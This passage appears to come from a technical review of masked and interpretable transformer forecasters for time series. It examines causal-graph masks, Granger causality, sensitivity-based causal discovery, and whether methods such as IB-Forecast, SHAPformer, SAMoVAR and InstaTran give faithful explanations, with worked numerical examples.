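A mask can block every forbidden input and still encode a false graph. *Control Foundation Models across Changing Block Diagrams* (2026) applies the forbidden-input check described above to a masked forecaster for control systems, where the block diagram shows which signals drive which. In a hospital or an economy, however, someone has to draw the graph from judgement or learn it from data, and could get it wrong.

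It would be convenient if a wrong graph always led to poor predictions, but it can also lead to better ones.

### A false graph that predicts better

Vowels and colleagues simulated four variables: a treatment $D$, an outcome $Y$, a variable $L_1$ that passes on part of the treatment's effect, and a variable $L_2$ that responds to both the treatment and the outcome. The equations are

$$L_1=0.8D+u_1,\qquad Y=0.8D+0.4L_1+u_Y,\qquad L_2=0.7Y+0.6D+u_2$$

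where $D$ and each noise term $u$ have a variance of 1. Raising $D$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 0.8 directly and by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 through $L_1$, so the total effect is 1.12.

They trained CaT, their masked transformer, with the true graph and with two false ones. The first false graph has arrows from $D$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ to $Y$, which is in effect the assumption behind an ordinary model that uses every available variable as a predictor. The second omits one arrow and reverses another. The table shows the mean squared error in predicting $Y$ and the error in the estimated effect of $D$ on $Y$, averaged over 30 simulations.

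| Model | Prediction error | Error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| CaT, true graph | 1.004 | 0.058 |
| CaT, first false graph | 0.555 | 2.314 |
| CaT, second false graph | 0.557 | 1.382 |
| Masked network without attention, true graph | 1.023 | 0.149 |
| Ordinary transformer, no graph | 0.615 | 2.379 |
| Random forest, no graph | 0.622 | 2.311 |

Both false graphs cut CaT's prediction error by almost half but made its estimate of the effect useless. With the first graph, the estimate was off by more than twice the true effect. Someone who chose between the graphs by prediction error would reject the true one.

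According to one sentence in the paper's main text, the correct graph gives the lowest prediction error. The table, its caption, the appendix and the equations all show the opposite, so the sentence is almost certainly a mistake.

The false graph predicts better because $L_2$ is a consequence of $Y$ and therefore contains information about it. Similarly, wet streets are evidence of rain, although wetting a street doesn't cause rain. A model with the true graph can't get its expected error below 1, the variance of the noise $u_Y$, but a model that also uses $L_2$ can recover part of that noise. Under the printed equations, its lowest possible error is $1/(1+0.7^2)$, or about 0.67.

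Under the same equations, the best prediction from all three variables is about $0.26D+0.27L_1+0.47L_2$. In the first false graph, neither $L_1$ nor $L_2$ depends on $D$, so the model holds both fixed when it changes the treatment. It therefore estimates an effect of 0.26 instead of 1.12.

This explains the direction of the published results but not their size. The published errors of 0.555 to 0.622 are below the minimum of 0.67, and the published error in the effect is 2.3 when it should be about 0.86. The data probably came from slightly different equations, or the paper contains another mistake. Neither would change the main point, which follows from the equations alone.

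### When conditions change

The false graph has an advantage only while $L_2$ keeps its relation to $Y$. Suppose a hospital starts recording $L_2$ in a way that no longer reflects the outcome, so that $L_2=0.6D+u_2$. Under the printed equations, the error of the model that relies on $L_2$ would rise from 0.67 to 1.37. The error of the model with the true graph would stay at 1 because that model doesn't use $L_2$.

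Vowels and colleagues report the same pattern in their own test, where models without a causal graph were highly sensitive to such shifts, while CaT and the masked network without attention remained stable. They compare this sensitivity to a problem in image classification, where a model learns to recognise camels partly by the sand behind them and then misclassifies a camel in a green field.

Even a model with the true graph is protected only against changes elsewhere in the system. If $L_1$ stopped affecting $Y$, the model's error would rise from 1 to 1.26, because the relation it had correctly learned would no longer hold.

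A test on data from changed conditions can therefore expose a false graph, but only if the change affects a link the model wrongly relies on. Vowels and colleagues measured prediction error on a randomly held-out fifth of their data. That kind of test can't expose a false graph, because every relation in the training data also holds in the test data.

The simulation makes a mask look especially valuable because one of the available variables misleads models that use it. On two standard benchmarks for estimating effects, ordinary models did as well as CaT or better. In data on American twins, used to estimate how birth weight affects survival, CaT's error on new cases was 0.0133, compared with 0.0072 for an ordinary transformer and 0.0084 for a random forest. On a 2016 benchmark with 77 simulated systems, a random forest's error in estimating individual effects was less than half of CaT's.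 Vowels and colleagues point out that these benchmarks all use the same simple graph, with one treatment, one outcome and possible confounders (variables that may affect both). Ordinary models already suit that graph, so a mask adds little.

Sometimes no amount of data from the same conditions can reveal a mistake in the assumed causes. *Use What You Know* (2026) studies models that estimate causal effects and can take a causal graph as an extra input. In one example, the data fit "$T$ causes $Y$" and "$Y$ causes $T$" equally well. A model that isn't given the direction returns an even mixture of the two possible answers, and one given the right direction returns the right effect. If the given direction is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, as with older causal methods.

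Vowels and colleagues advise people who are unsure of their graph to include more arrows rather than fewer, because leaving one out is the stronger assumption. This helps with missing causes, but not with an arrow that points the wrong way, like the one from $L_2$ to $Y$ in the first false graph.

### What Granger causality can and can't establish

A forecasting model is less likely to mistake an effect for a cause, because it uses only the past and an effect can't precede its cause. Designers who don't have a causal graph therefore often try to infer one from the forecasts, using Granger causality.

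The usual test fits two models, one with the candidate series $X$ and one without it, and compares the variances of their errors in forecasting $Y$:

$$\text{index}_{X\to Y}=\ln\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{without }X}}{\sigma^2_{\text{with }X}}$$

If the variance is 1.25 without $X$ and 1.00 with it, the index is 0.22. If $X$ doesn't help, the index is 0.

Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality*, compute this index with a transformer. They regard attention weights as a useful indicator of causal links and use them to choose which past time steps to keep. But they measure the links between variables by how much the error grows when they block a variable, not by reading the weights directly. They train the model once, then block one variable at a time by setting its scores to minus infinity.

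The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a true link scores higher than a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On simulated data with random delays, the transformer scored between 0.70 and 0.78, and a standard linear test scored between 0.47 and 0.67.

Blocking a variable in a trained model is a shortcut for fitting a new model without it, but the two can give different results. Suppose two gauges stand a few metres apart on the same river. A model fitted without one gauge would use the other instead, so both would have a low index. A trained model that happened to rely on the first gauge would forecast badly if that gauge were blocked. Blocking therefore shows which inputs this model depends on, which may differ from the inputs needed for a good forecast.

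Even a real Granger-causal link may not be causal, because two series can share a cause that nobody recorded. For example, two separate rivers might be fed by rain from the same hills, with a gauge on each river but no rainfall record. If the water reaches the first gauge an hour earlier, that gauge's past readings will improve forecasts for the second. But damming the first river would not affect the second, so a mask with an arrow from the first gauge to the second would improve the forecasts while showing a causal link that doesn't exist.

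### Learning a graph from the mean and the variance

The graph that *Mask2Cause* learns through its gates can be interpreted causally only under five assumptions. No variable may be an exact function of others, and no hidden variable may affect two or more of the recorded ones. Causes must take time to act, and their effects must not cancel out exactly. The relations must stay the same over time and fit within the history the model receives.

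Even if all five hold, the graph depends on what the model learns to forecast. Suppose news coverage doesn't move a share price up or down on average but makes its daily swings larger. The best forecast of the average return is the same with or without the news, so a model trained to minimise squared error has no reason to open the gate from the news to the price. *Mask2Cause* therefore has a second version that forecasts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and minimises

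$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If returns have a variance of 1 on half of all days and 9 on the rest, and the news shows which kind of day is coming, this loss averages about 1.05 with the news and 1.30 without it. The average squared error is 5 in both cases.

The table shows how well the two versions recovered known graphs, as AUROC. Ranges cover several settings or networks.

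| Data | Forecasts the mean only | Forecasts mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, 10 variables | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Vector autoregression, 10 variables | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Series modelled on medical records | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Series modelled on air-quality records | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Series modelled on traffic records | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gene networks, 21 time points | 0.53–0.67 | 0.56–0.70 |
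| About half of the links affect only variance | 0.764 | 0.998 |
| All links affect only variance | 0.521 | 1.000 |

When every link between variables affected only variance, the first version identified the links no better than chance, and the second identified them perfectly. A learned mask can thus omit every real cause of this kind without increasing squared error. RHINO, an earlier method that also models changing noise, scored 1.000 on the same data, so the second version's success comes from its training objective rather than its mask. The second version did slightly worse than the first on the series modelled on medical and air-quality records.

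The results on gene networks are a reason not to treat the near-perfect scores on simpler systems as typical, since the learned graphs had an AUROC of at most 0.70. Even so, when the paper used these graphs to remove inputs from forecasting models, the mean squared error fell by 31 to 41%. This is a second example of forecast accuracy being a poor guide to whether the graph is correct. With only 21 time points, a model with many inputs easily fits noise, so a graph may improve the forecasts just by removing inputs, even if many of its links are wrong.

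### Hidden causes and changing links

*Mask2Cause* also tests what happens when two of its assumptions fail. In the first test, a series hidden from the model drives four of ten recorded variables. The test checks whether the model finds false links among those four.

On the linear data, AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.795 for the version that forecasts only the mean and to 0.822 for the other. The false links among the four variables scored 22% and 10% higher, respectively, than other false links. As in the two-rivers problem, each of the four variables carries information about the hidden series and so helps to forecast the others.

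On Lorenz-96, the hidden series hardly mattered. AUROC stayed at 0.98 to 0.99, and the scores of false links rose by only about 1%. The paper suggests that nonlinear dynamics make the hidden series harder to recover from the other variables. That may be right, but someone with real data won't know which of the two cases theirs resembles, because a hidden cause isn't in the data and the false links it creates improve the forecasts.

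In the second test, one link exists only in the later half of the series. The model gave it 82 to 95% of the average score of the permanent links, so the learned graph was roughly the union of the graphs for the two periods. The paper calls this a safe kind of failure for screening, because a researcher collecting candidate links won't miss one. It is less safe when the graph is used to explain forecasts, because an explanation of a forecast from the first half would cite a cause that was not yet acting.

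### Reading causes from sensitivity instead of attention

*Mask2Cause* takes its graph from the gates, which are model parameters and stay the same for every forecast. Other researchers who look for causes in a trained transformer also avoid taking them directly from the attention weights. *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) comes closest to doing so, because it starts from sparsified attention scores, but it adds a separate module to verify the links.

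Kong, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *CausalFormer* that attention weights describe only one component, while later layers and activation functions also shape the forecast. They use relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes credit backwards from the forecast. If a unit has the value 8 because it adds 2 × 3 and 1 × 2, the first input gets three quarters of the unit's credit and the second gets one quarter. In *CausalFormer*, the credit reaches the individual attention weights, and a large weight gets little credit if later layers make little use of what it passes on. The method then multiplies the credit by the size of the gradient and keeps the links with the highest scores.

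Kong and colleagues tested the benefit of this step on simulated brain scans from 28 networks, scoring the reported links by F1. F1 was 0.44 when they took the links directly from the attention weights and the weights of an earlier filtering step, and 0.66 with the full method. Both used the same kind of trained model, so the gain came from how they read it. However, results varied a good deal between networks, and the method was poor at finding how long each cause takes to act.

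Kong and colleagues also applied the method to sea temperatures in the North Atlantic, where the links it found generally followed known ocean currents. This match is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the links are plausible, because nobody has a complete list of the true links to compare them with.

*Transforming Causality* measures sensitivity more directly. It slightly raises and lowers one input at one time step, records how the forecast changes, and averages the result over the training data. It reports a link if the largest average change for that pair of variables is at least 15% of the largest change for that target. Its F1 scores were 0.83 on simple simulated graphs, 0.84 on Lorenz-96 and 0.80 on the simulated brain scans, compared with 0.74, 0.69 and 0.66 for *CausalFormer*. However, the published procedure averages signed changes, so if an input raises the forecast half the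 time and lowers it equally the other half, the average is zero and the method misses the link.

These scores support the method of reading the graph, but not the masks built from prior knowledge. The paper proposes that experts inspect the graph, delete links they consider spurious and retrain the model with a mask that excludes them, but it reports no results from models retrained this way. If an expert deletes a link from a real cause, the retrained model's graph should also omit that link.

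### A theorem about sensitivity

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* gives a theoretical reason to use sensitivities. Let $p$ be the true probability distribution of variable $i$ at time $t$, given the recorded past. The theorem states that variable $j$ is a direct cause of $i$ with a delay of $\ell$ steps exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(x_{i,t}\mid\text{past})}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right]>0$$

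A small change in the cause's past value must change the distribution of the effect, at least some of the time. Squaring prevents positive and negative changes from cancelling. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the expression is positive exactly when the best possible forecast has a positive average squared slope with respect to that past value. Suppose the best forecast of the downstream river level is 0.6 times the upstream level an hour ago plus 0.3 times its own last value. The squared slopes are 0.36 and 0.09. Rainfall does not appear in the forecast, so its slope is zero and it is not a direct cause.

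The theorem needs four main assumptions, besides technical conditions that make the slopes well defined:

- Hidden variables must not create a dependence between a variable and series that don't cause it.
- No cause may act within the same time step.
- The model's window must be long enough to include every direct cause.
- Effects must not cancel out in a way that hides a real link.

The first is somewhat weaker than a ban on all hidden common causes, but it still excludes the two rivers.

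The theorem is about the true distribution, and the paper notes that any model that fits this distribution could be used, not only the transformers in its title. The theorem applies to a trained transformer only as far as the transformer fits the distribution. The paper's default training loss is squared error, which, as *Mask2Cause* shows, gives no signal for causes that affect only variance.

The theorem doesn't apply to attention weights. The paper rejects them as a measure of causes because of the mixing across layers described earlier. A slope measures the combined effect of every path from input to output, including paths outside attention.

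In the main experiments, the researchers trained transformers on simulated data, with a separate token for each variable at each time step. They estimated the sensitivities by relevance propagation and kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring causes for each variable. They varied the number of variables, the longest delay, the shape of the relations and the number of regimes, and compared the results with those of established methods for finding causes.

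The transformer matched or outperformed the other methods overall, and was consistently better when there were many variables or long delays. It also kept improving with more data, while older methods could do well with less data on simple linear systems. When the data contained many regimes and too few examples of each, the transformer tended to rely on spurious correlations.

Hidden variables were again the main weakness. As their number grew, the transformer produced more false links, and its performance fell more than that of traditional methods that favour sparse graphs. Accuracy improved substantially when the transformer's graph was passed to a separate statistical method designed for hidden causes, which could remove false links.

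If the assumptions fail, the sensitivities still describe the forecaster. In the two-river example, a high sensitivity to the first gauge would correctly show that the forecast for the second depends on it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the first river affects the second.

### A constraint that only has to forecast well

Some constraints on attention make no claim about which variables cause which. *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting* (Hegazy, Mahoney and Erichson, 2026) adjusts attention scores so that older observations get less weight. "Causal" in the title refers to order in time. One version subtracts $\alpha\log t$ from the score of an observation $t$ steps back, which divides the exponential of that score by $t^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$ and otherwise equal scores, an observation ten steps back gets a tenth of the weight of the most recent one.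 Weight falls slowly with distance, and no distant observation is blocked, so the model can still use a distant event if its score is high enough.

They chose this form because correlations in many physical systems decline in a similar way, and they support the choice with results on forecasting benchmarks, where their models were competitive with others and often better. Such results are the right kind of evidence for a constraint meant to improve forecasts. Showing that a mask represents causes requires other evidence, such as experiments that change the supposed cause or data from conditions in which the false links would break.

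If the grid shows most of the model's weight on the last few days, part of that pattern comes from the adjustment formula. To find out how much comes from the data, a reader would have to compare the weights with those the formula alone would produce.

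## Can a forecaster be built so that its explanation determines its forecast?

A structural mask limits which inputs a forecast can use, but it doesn't show which of those inputs the model used on a given day. Some designers therefore make the explanation a step in the calculation, so the model has to compute its forecast from the explanation.

Researchers from both sides of the 2019 dispute worked together on an early version of this idea for text. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) used one model to score the words of a text, kept only the highest-scoring words, and trained a separate classifier on those alone. The scores can come from attention weights and don't have to be faithful, because the classifier never receives the other words. Its prediction can therefore depend only on the kept words, however complex the classifier is.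 But because it can be complex, a reader may learn which words it used but not how.

### IB-Forecast: computing the forecast from open patches

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, applied a similar idea to forecasting. Their model, IB-Forecast, first removes what is regular about each variable. It subtracts the variable's average over the input window, $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation, $\sigma$, and subtracts a learned seasonal profile $Q$, such as a typical daily curve:

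$$D=\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}-Q$$

Suppose electricity demand averaged 100 over the window with a standard deviation of 20, and the profile is 1.5 at 6 pm. The usual demand at 6 pm is then 100 + 20 × 1.5 = 130. If the actual reading was 142, the deviation $D$ is (142 − 130) / 20 = 0.6.

The model cuts the deviations into patches of 12 time steps. A small transformer, the gate network, sets a gate to 1 (open) or 0 (closed) for each patch of each variable. Another network, the readout, receives the deviations multiplied by their gates and predicts future deviations. If it predicts a deviation of 0.4 for 6 pm tomorrow, the forecast is 100 + 20 × (1.5 + 0.4) = 138. During training, a penalty keeps the share of open gates close to a budget that the user sets.

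The explanation consists of the open patches, their deviations, and the disclosed average, standard deviation and seasonal profile.

If the gate for the 6 pm reading is closed, the readout receives 0 instead of 0.6, as if demand had been 130. The model therefore treats the patch as following the usual pattern. Setting the raw reading to zero would instead have given the model a demand of 0, which never occurs. Closing the gate largely answers the objection that removal tests use unfamiliar inputs, because an ordinary evening is a realistic input and the readout was trained with closed patches from the start. Demand may still have been unusual when a gate is closed. In the example it was 142, and the gate may be closed because the extra 12 doesn't help the forecast.

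### How accurate and how faithful is it?

Averaged over five datasets, IB-Forecast had a mean squared error of 0.344, compared with 0.420 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) and 0.343 for TQNet, the best forecaster without a built-in explanation. On data from 862 road sensors, however, IB-Forecast's error was 9% higher than TQNet's. The averaged errors may not all come from sparse models, because the 20% budget appears in the paper's implementation notes only for the explanation experiments. In a separate test on three datasets, models that used 13 to 20% of the input had errors at most 3.5% higher than models that could use all of it.

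Zheng and colleagues measured faithfulness as comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how far the forecast moves when the top inputs are removed, and sufficiency is how far it moves when only those inputs are kept. Both are measured relative to how far the forecast moves when everything is masked, so a perfect score is about 1. For each model, they replaced missing values with the usual pattern or the window's average.

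| Explanation | Electrical transformers, hourly | Electrical transformers, every 15 minutes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own gates | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Effect of masking each IB-Forecast patch separately | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Random ranking of IB-Forecast's inputs | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| DLinear's coefficients | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| TFT's attention × variable selection weights | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

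TFT got its lowest score because keeping only its top inputs changed the forecast more than twice as much as masking every input. This result gives little support for reading TFT's weights as importance, but the comparison favours IB-Forecast because TFT had not learned to forecast with missing inputs and Zheng and colleagues used a reduced version of it.

Another limit of the test is that a low score doesn't prove an explanation wrong. DLinear is a linear forecaster, so its coefficients give the exact contribution of every past value. It still scored only 0.387 on the hourly data, because its forecasts depend on the whole window and no small set of inputs can reproduce them. The score therefore depends on how concentrated the contributions are, as well as on how faithful the explanation is.

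The gates can fail without making the forecasts less accurate. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the hard gates with soft ones that let a fraction of every patch through, the error on the hourly data fell slightly, from 0.388 to 0.378, but the faithfulness score also fell, from 0.96 to 0.62.

### What a closed patch can still do

The content of a closed patch never reaches the readout, but it reaches the gate network. Changing a closed patch can therefore change the forecast by opening or closing gates elsewhere. It can also change the window's average and standard deviation. The guarantee holds only while the gates and these disclosed values stay fixed.

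If the gates were fixed, keeping only the open patches would reproduce the forecast exactly. In Zheng and colleagues' published test, the forecast moved 7 to 13% as far as it did when everything was masked. They had frozen the average and standard deviation, so the forecast probably moved because the gate network selected different patches once the closed ones had changed.

The selection can even encode the answer by itself. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied explanation methods that train a selector together with a predictor. One method classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. One pixel can't show which digit someone wrote, but the selector had classified the whole image and encoded the result in the pixel's position.

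Jethani and colleagues also proved that such methods can leave out inputs whose only role is to determine which other inputs matter. In their example of patients with chest pain, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death if troponin, a marker of heart damage, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if troponin is normal. A selector can use troponin to choose between the scan and the X-ray without selecting troponin itself, so the explanation would omit a measurement that affected every prediction.

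IB-Forecast also trains its gate network and readout together. With 96 time steps of history, each variable has eight gates, which allow 256 patterns. In the version for datasets with few variables, the gate network compares patches from all variables, while the readout forecasts each variable from its own patches. One variable can then influence another's forecast only by changing the other variable's gates, and the open patches used for that forecast would not include any from the variable that caused the change. Zheng and colleagues report no test for signals hidden in the gate pattern. A suitable test, proposed by Jethani and colleagues, is to train a separate predictor on randomly masked inputs, so that it can't learn a code from the gate pattern, and check whether the selected inputs still predict well.

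### Choosing the right patch, and explaining its effect

Zheng and colleagues also made artificial data in which a short pulse affected future values, and added a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse as a decoy. IB-Forecast separated the true pulse from the rest of the input with an AUROC of 0.878. TFT scored 0.493, about chance, and PatchDecomp, which adds up a contribution from each patch, scored 0.815.

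This success depended on a setting that controls how strongly training penalises open gates. With the setting at 0.1, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.88. At 0.02, it fell to between 0.09 and 0.36 because the model selected the decoy. The published settings use 0.02 for seven of the eight real datasets. The open patches can therefore be faithful to the model without being causes of the outcome it forecasts.

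The open patches also don't show whether a deviation raised or lowered the forecast, or by how much. That depends on the readout, which is a neural network on several of the datasets. Zheng and colleagues tried to add a component that would show which inputs drive which part of the forecast. It worked on artificial data with known drivers, but on the real benchmarks its contribution shrank to zero, and they left it out of the final model.

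### SHAPformer: dividing the forecast among its inputs

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) presents SHAPformer, a forecaster whose explanations show whether each input raised or lowered the forecast, and by how much. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs, and the result is the forecast.

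Suppose a model forecasts a demand of 100 without any inputs, 110 from temperature alone, 130 from past demand alone and 150 from both. Temperature adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Past demand adds 30 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 35. The two values sum to 50, the difference between the forecast with both inputs and the forecast with neither.

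With $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq V\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $V$ is the set of all inputs and $f(S)$ is the forecast from the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Most forecasters can't run with inputs missing, so common explanation methods fill the gaps with values sampled from other dates. This can put a value from Friday noon right after one from Monday midnight. SHAPformer instead sets the attention scores of missing inputs to minus infinity. During training, each group of inputs has a 50% chance of being absent, so the model learns to forecast from whatever remains.

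For a German grid operator's data, the inputs fall into 13 groups: the demand on each of the past seven days, the hour, the weekday, the month, holidays, temperature and precipitation. These groups form 8,192 combinations. SHAPformer uses a variant of Shapley values that first treats the past week's demand as one input alongside the six others, then divides the week's share among the seven days.

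If the training masks are independent, the model receives the complete input only about once in 8,192 examples. Its forecasts of the next week's demand were still almost as good as those of the same transformer trained without masks (root mean squared error of 265.9 megawatts, against 263.1). An explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard sampling method, but training took about 13 times as long as without masks.

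TFT's error on these data was 390.8 megawatts. Hertel and colleagues attribute the gap between the two models partly to variation between training runs and partly to TFT's causal mask, which stops the first days of a forecast from using information about holidays later in the week. The gap therefore doesn't show that SHAPformer's kind of explanation improves accuracy. On their artificial data, the errors were 0.060 for SHAPformer and 0.059 for TFT.

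### Do Shapley values show how the model used its inputs?

Because Hertel and colleagues had written the rules that generated the artificial data, they could compute Shapley values for those rules. SHAPformer's average importances were close to these values, except that it underestimated the effect of the month. Neither of TFT's two sets of variable weights, for past and future inputs, resembled the rules' Shapley values. TFT also gave some importance to two series of pure noise. Hertel and colleagues judged the match from charts and don't report a score.

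However, the true values describe the data, and a trained network may have learned something else, so an explanation could be faithful to the network without matching them. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It makes the result better evidence that SHAPformer learned the right relations than that TFT's weights are an unfaithful explanation of TFT.

On the real data, SHAPformer's explanation of one late-December forecast showed that the month strongly lowered the expected demand, while the absence of holidays raised it on working days. The model apparently uses low demand as its baseline for December and adjusts upwards for ordinary working days. The explanation comes close to describing how the model uses the calendar, which a list of important inputs would not have shown.

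But different calculations can have the same Shapley values. Suppose a model's river forecast is 100 without any gauge readings and 150 with either or both of two gauges. The first gauge added raises the forecast by 50 and the second adds nothing, so each gauge's Shapley value, averaged over both orders, is 25. A second model that starts at 100 and adds 25 for each gauge would have the same values. Losing one gauge would leave the first model's forecast at 150 but lower the second model's to 125. This difference would show up in the individual masked runs but not in the Shapley values.

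When both gauges are present, the first model might even rely on only one of them. The other would still get half the credit, from runs in which the gauge the model relies on was missing. Hertel and colleagues regard sharing credit among related inputs as an advantage because it reflects the relations in the data, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know which gauge a particular forecast relied on.

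### SAMoVAR: coefficients that change with the input

In a vector autoregression, the older model from economics, the coefficients do show how each input affects the forecast. The model is

$$y_t=\nu+\sum_{i=1}^{L}A_i\,y_{t-i}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ holds the values of all the series at time $t$, $\nu$ is a constant, each $A_i$ is a matrix of coefficients for the values $i$ steps back, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part the model can't predict. For an upstream and a downstream river level, measured from their averages, a model with one lag might have

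$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0\\0.6&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

If the upstream level is now 10 and the downstream level is 5, the next downstream level should be 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.5. Raising the upstream reading by 1 always raises this forecast by 0.6. The zero means the upstream forecast doesn't use the downstream level.

Lu and Yang (2025), in *Linear Transformers as VAR Models*, showed that one kind of attention has a similar form. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value vector directly by its score, so the multipliers can be negative and need not sum to 1. With the vectors written as columns, the output is

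$$o_t=\sum_i v_i\,(q_t^\top k_i)=\sum_i A_{t,i}\,k_i,\qquad A_{t,i}=v_i\,q_t^\top$$

The second form treats the keys as the observations and the matrices $A_{t,i}$ as their coefficients. For example, if $q_t=(1,2)$, $k_i=(3,1)$ and $v_i=(2,-1)$, the score is 5 and the contribution is (10, −5). The matrix $v_iq_t^\top$ has rows (2, 4) and (−1, −2), and multiplying it by $k_i$ gives (10, −5) again.

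An ordinary transformer loses this form when it stacks layers, because feed-forward steps come between them. Lu and Yang's model, SAMoVAR, puts all the feed-forward steps first. The attention layers that follow compute their queries and value vectors from the processed tokens $x_j$, and use the previous layer's output as keys. The result of the whole stack is then a sum of coefficient matrices times processed tokens:

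$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t} C_{t,j}\,x_j$$

Each $C_{t,j}$ adds up all the routes from token $j$ to position $t$. With three layers, a token ten steps back has 66 routes that use every layer. Attention rollout also adds up routes but must approximate what happens between layers, whereas this sum is exact for SAMoVAR's attention layers. Normalisation and a linear step then turn the attention layers' output into the forecast.

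### What the changing coefficients can and can't explain

The coefficients describe exactly how one window's processed tokens combine, but not what would happen if a reading changed, because the coefficients would change too. Suppose a model's coefficient always equals the reading it multiplies. With a reading of 3, the forecast is 3 × 3 = 9. Someone who kept the coefficient at 3 would expect a reading of 4 to give 12, but the model would forecast 16. SAMoVAR has the same problem because its coefficient $A_{t,i}$ depends on token $i$ through the value vector $v_i$.

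Almost any forecast can be written as an input times a coefficient that depends on the input, so the form alone explains little. SAMoVAR restricts how it computes its coefficients, which may make them easier to study. But Chen and Wang point out that standard Granger tests and impulse responses require fixed coefficients, and SAMoVAR's still vary with the input.

The observations are also hard to interpret. Each $x_j$ is a patch of readings after three feed-forward steps, so a coefficient of 0.5 doesn't mean that an extra megawatt in the readings adds half a megawatt to the forecast. SAMoVAR represents the influence of other series through a token that mixes all the series with learned weights, so with 862 road sensors, a coefficient on that token doesn't identify any one sensor.

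Fixed coefficients would be easier to interpret, but they made forecasts less accurate in Lu and Yang's experiments. On road traffic data, the mean squared error was 0.391 for SAMoVAR, 0.438 for an ordinary linear transformer and 0.717 for a version with the same coefficients in every window. On weather data, the errors were 0.214, 0.217 and 0.247. The fixed version also had only one autoregressive layer, so its fixed coefficients may not account for the whole difference.

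The plain-language summary of *Linear Transformers as VAR Models* describes SAMoVAR as "clearly showing how past data affects future outcomes". The evidence comes from artificial data that Lu and Yang generated with vector autoregressions of two series. In the examples shown, SAMoVAR's map of contributions resembles the true one more closely than the linear transformer's attention grid does, and routes through the other series are stronger where the true coefficients are larger. This is encouraging, but it rests on pictures of a few examples with no numerical score, and the true coefficients were fixed, which is the easiest case to interpret. On the real datasets, Lu and Yang measured accuracy and the amount of computation required, but not whether the coefficients predict how a forecast moves when a past reading changes.

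## What would show that a masked forecaster is interpretable and not only constrained?

IB-Forecast makes the explanation part of the calculation. Most designers of masked forecasters instead limit attention to links they believe are causal, train the model, and then present the weights on those links as its reasons. A forecaster for the Han River in Seoul is a good test case because its designers describe their causal knowledge, mask and evidence in detail.

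### A forecaster for the Han River

The Jamsu Bridge is a low road bridge that often floods. In 2020 it was under water for 232 hours in a row. *Interpretable Water Level Forecaster with Spatiotemporal Causal Attention Mechanisms* (Hong, Choi and Jeon, 2023) presents InstaTran, a transformer that uses data from the past 48 hours to forecast the water level at the bridge for the next 12. For each hour it forecasts several quantiles, such as the level that the river should have a 90% chance of staying below.

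InstaTran uses 16 hourly measurements in four groups: rainfall at three weather stations, the water level at Ganghwa Bridge, five measurements at Paldang Dam, and seven at four bridges in the city, including Jamsu. The mask permits four links between groups. Rainfall may influence the dam and the city bridges, and the dam and Ganghwa Bridge may each influence the city bridges. Measurements may also attend to others in their own group. The link from Ganghwa to the city runs upstream because the tide comes up the river from the sea and raises the water at Ganghwa first.

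The model applies this mask when the 16 measurements attend to each other within each hour. It then attends over the hours with an ordinary causal mask and repeats the masked attention between measurements. Finally, it pools the 16 resulting vectors using variable selection weights like those in the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), and computes the forecast from the result. Hong and colleagues treat these pooling weights as the importance of each measurement and compare them with TFT's. The table shows sums of the average importances in the 2021 test data.

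| Measurements | TFT | InstaTran |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall (3) | 0.086 | 0.195 |
| Ganghwa Bridge (1) | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| Paldang Dam (5) | 0.218 | 0.273 |
| Past level at Jamsu Bridge (1) | 0.249 | 0.084 |
| Other city measurements (6) | 0.191 | 0.264 |

TFT's column adds up to less than 1, probably because TFT also gives weight to calendar inputs. Hong and colleagues argue that TFT relies too much on past water levels at the bridge and too little on the factors that affect the river, while InstaTran gives rainfall the larger role that their graph implies.

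Several results support the case for InstaTran. Its forecasting loss was 16 to 20% lower with the mask than without it. The weights on permitted links clearly differed between a dry day and a rainy one, a change the mask doesn't dictate. The model's attention over time also followed a 12-hour rhythm, which fits the tides, although nobody had built knowledge of tides into the model. This rhythm became unclear without the mask.

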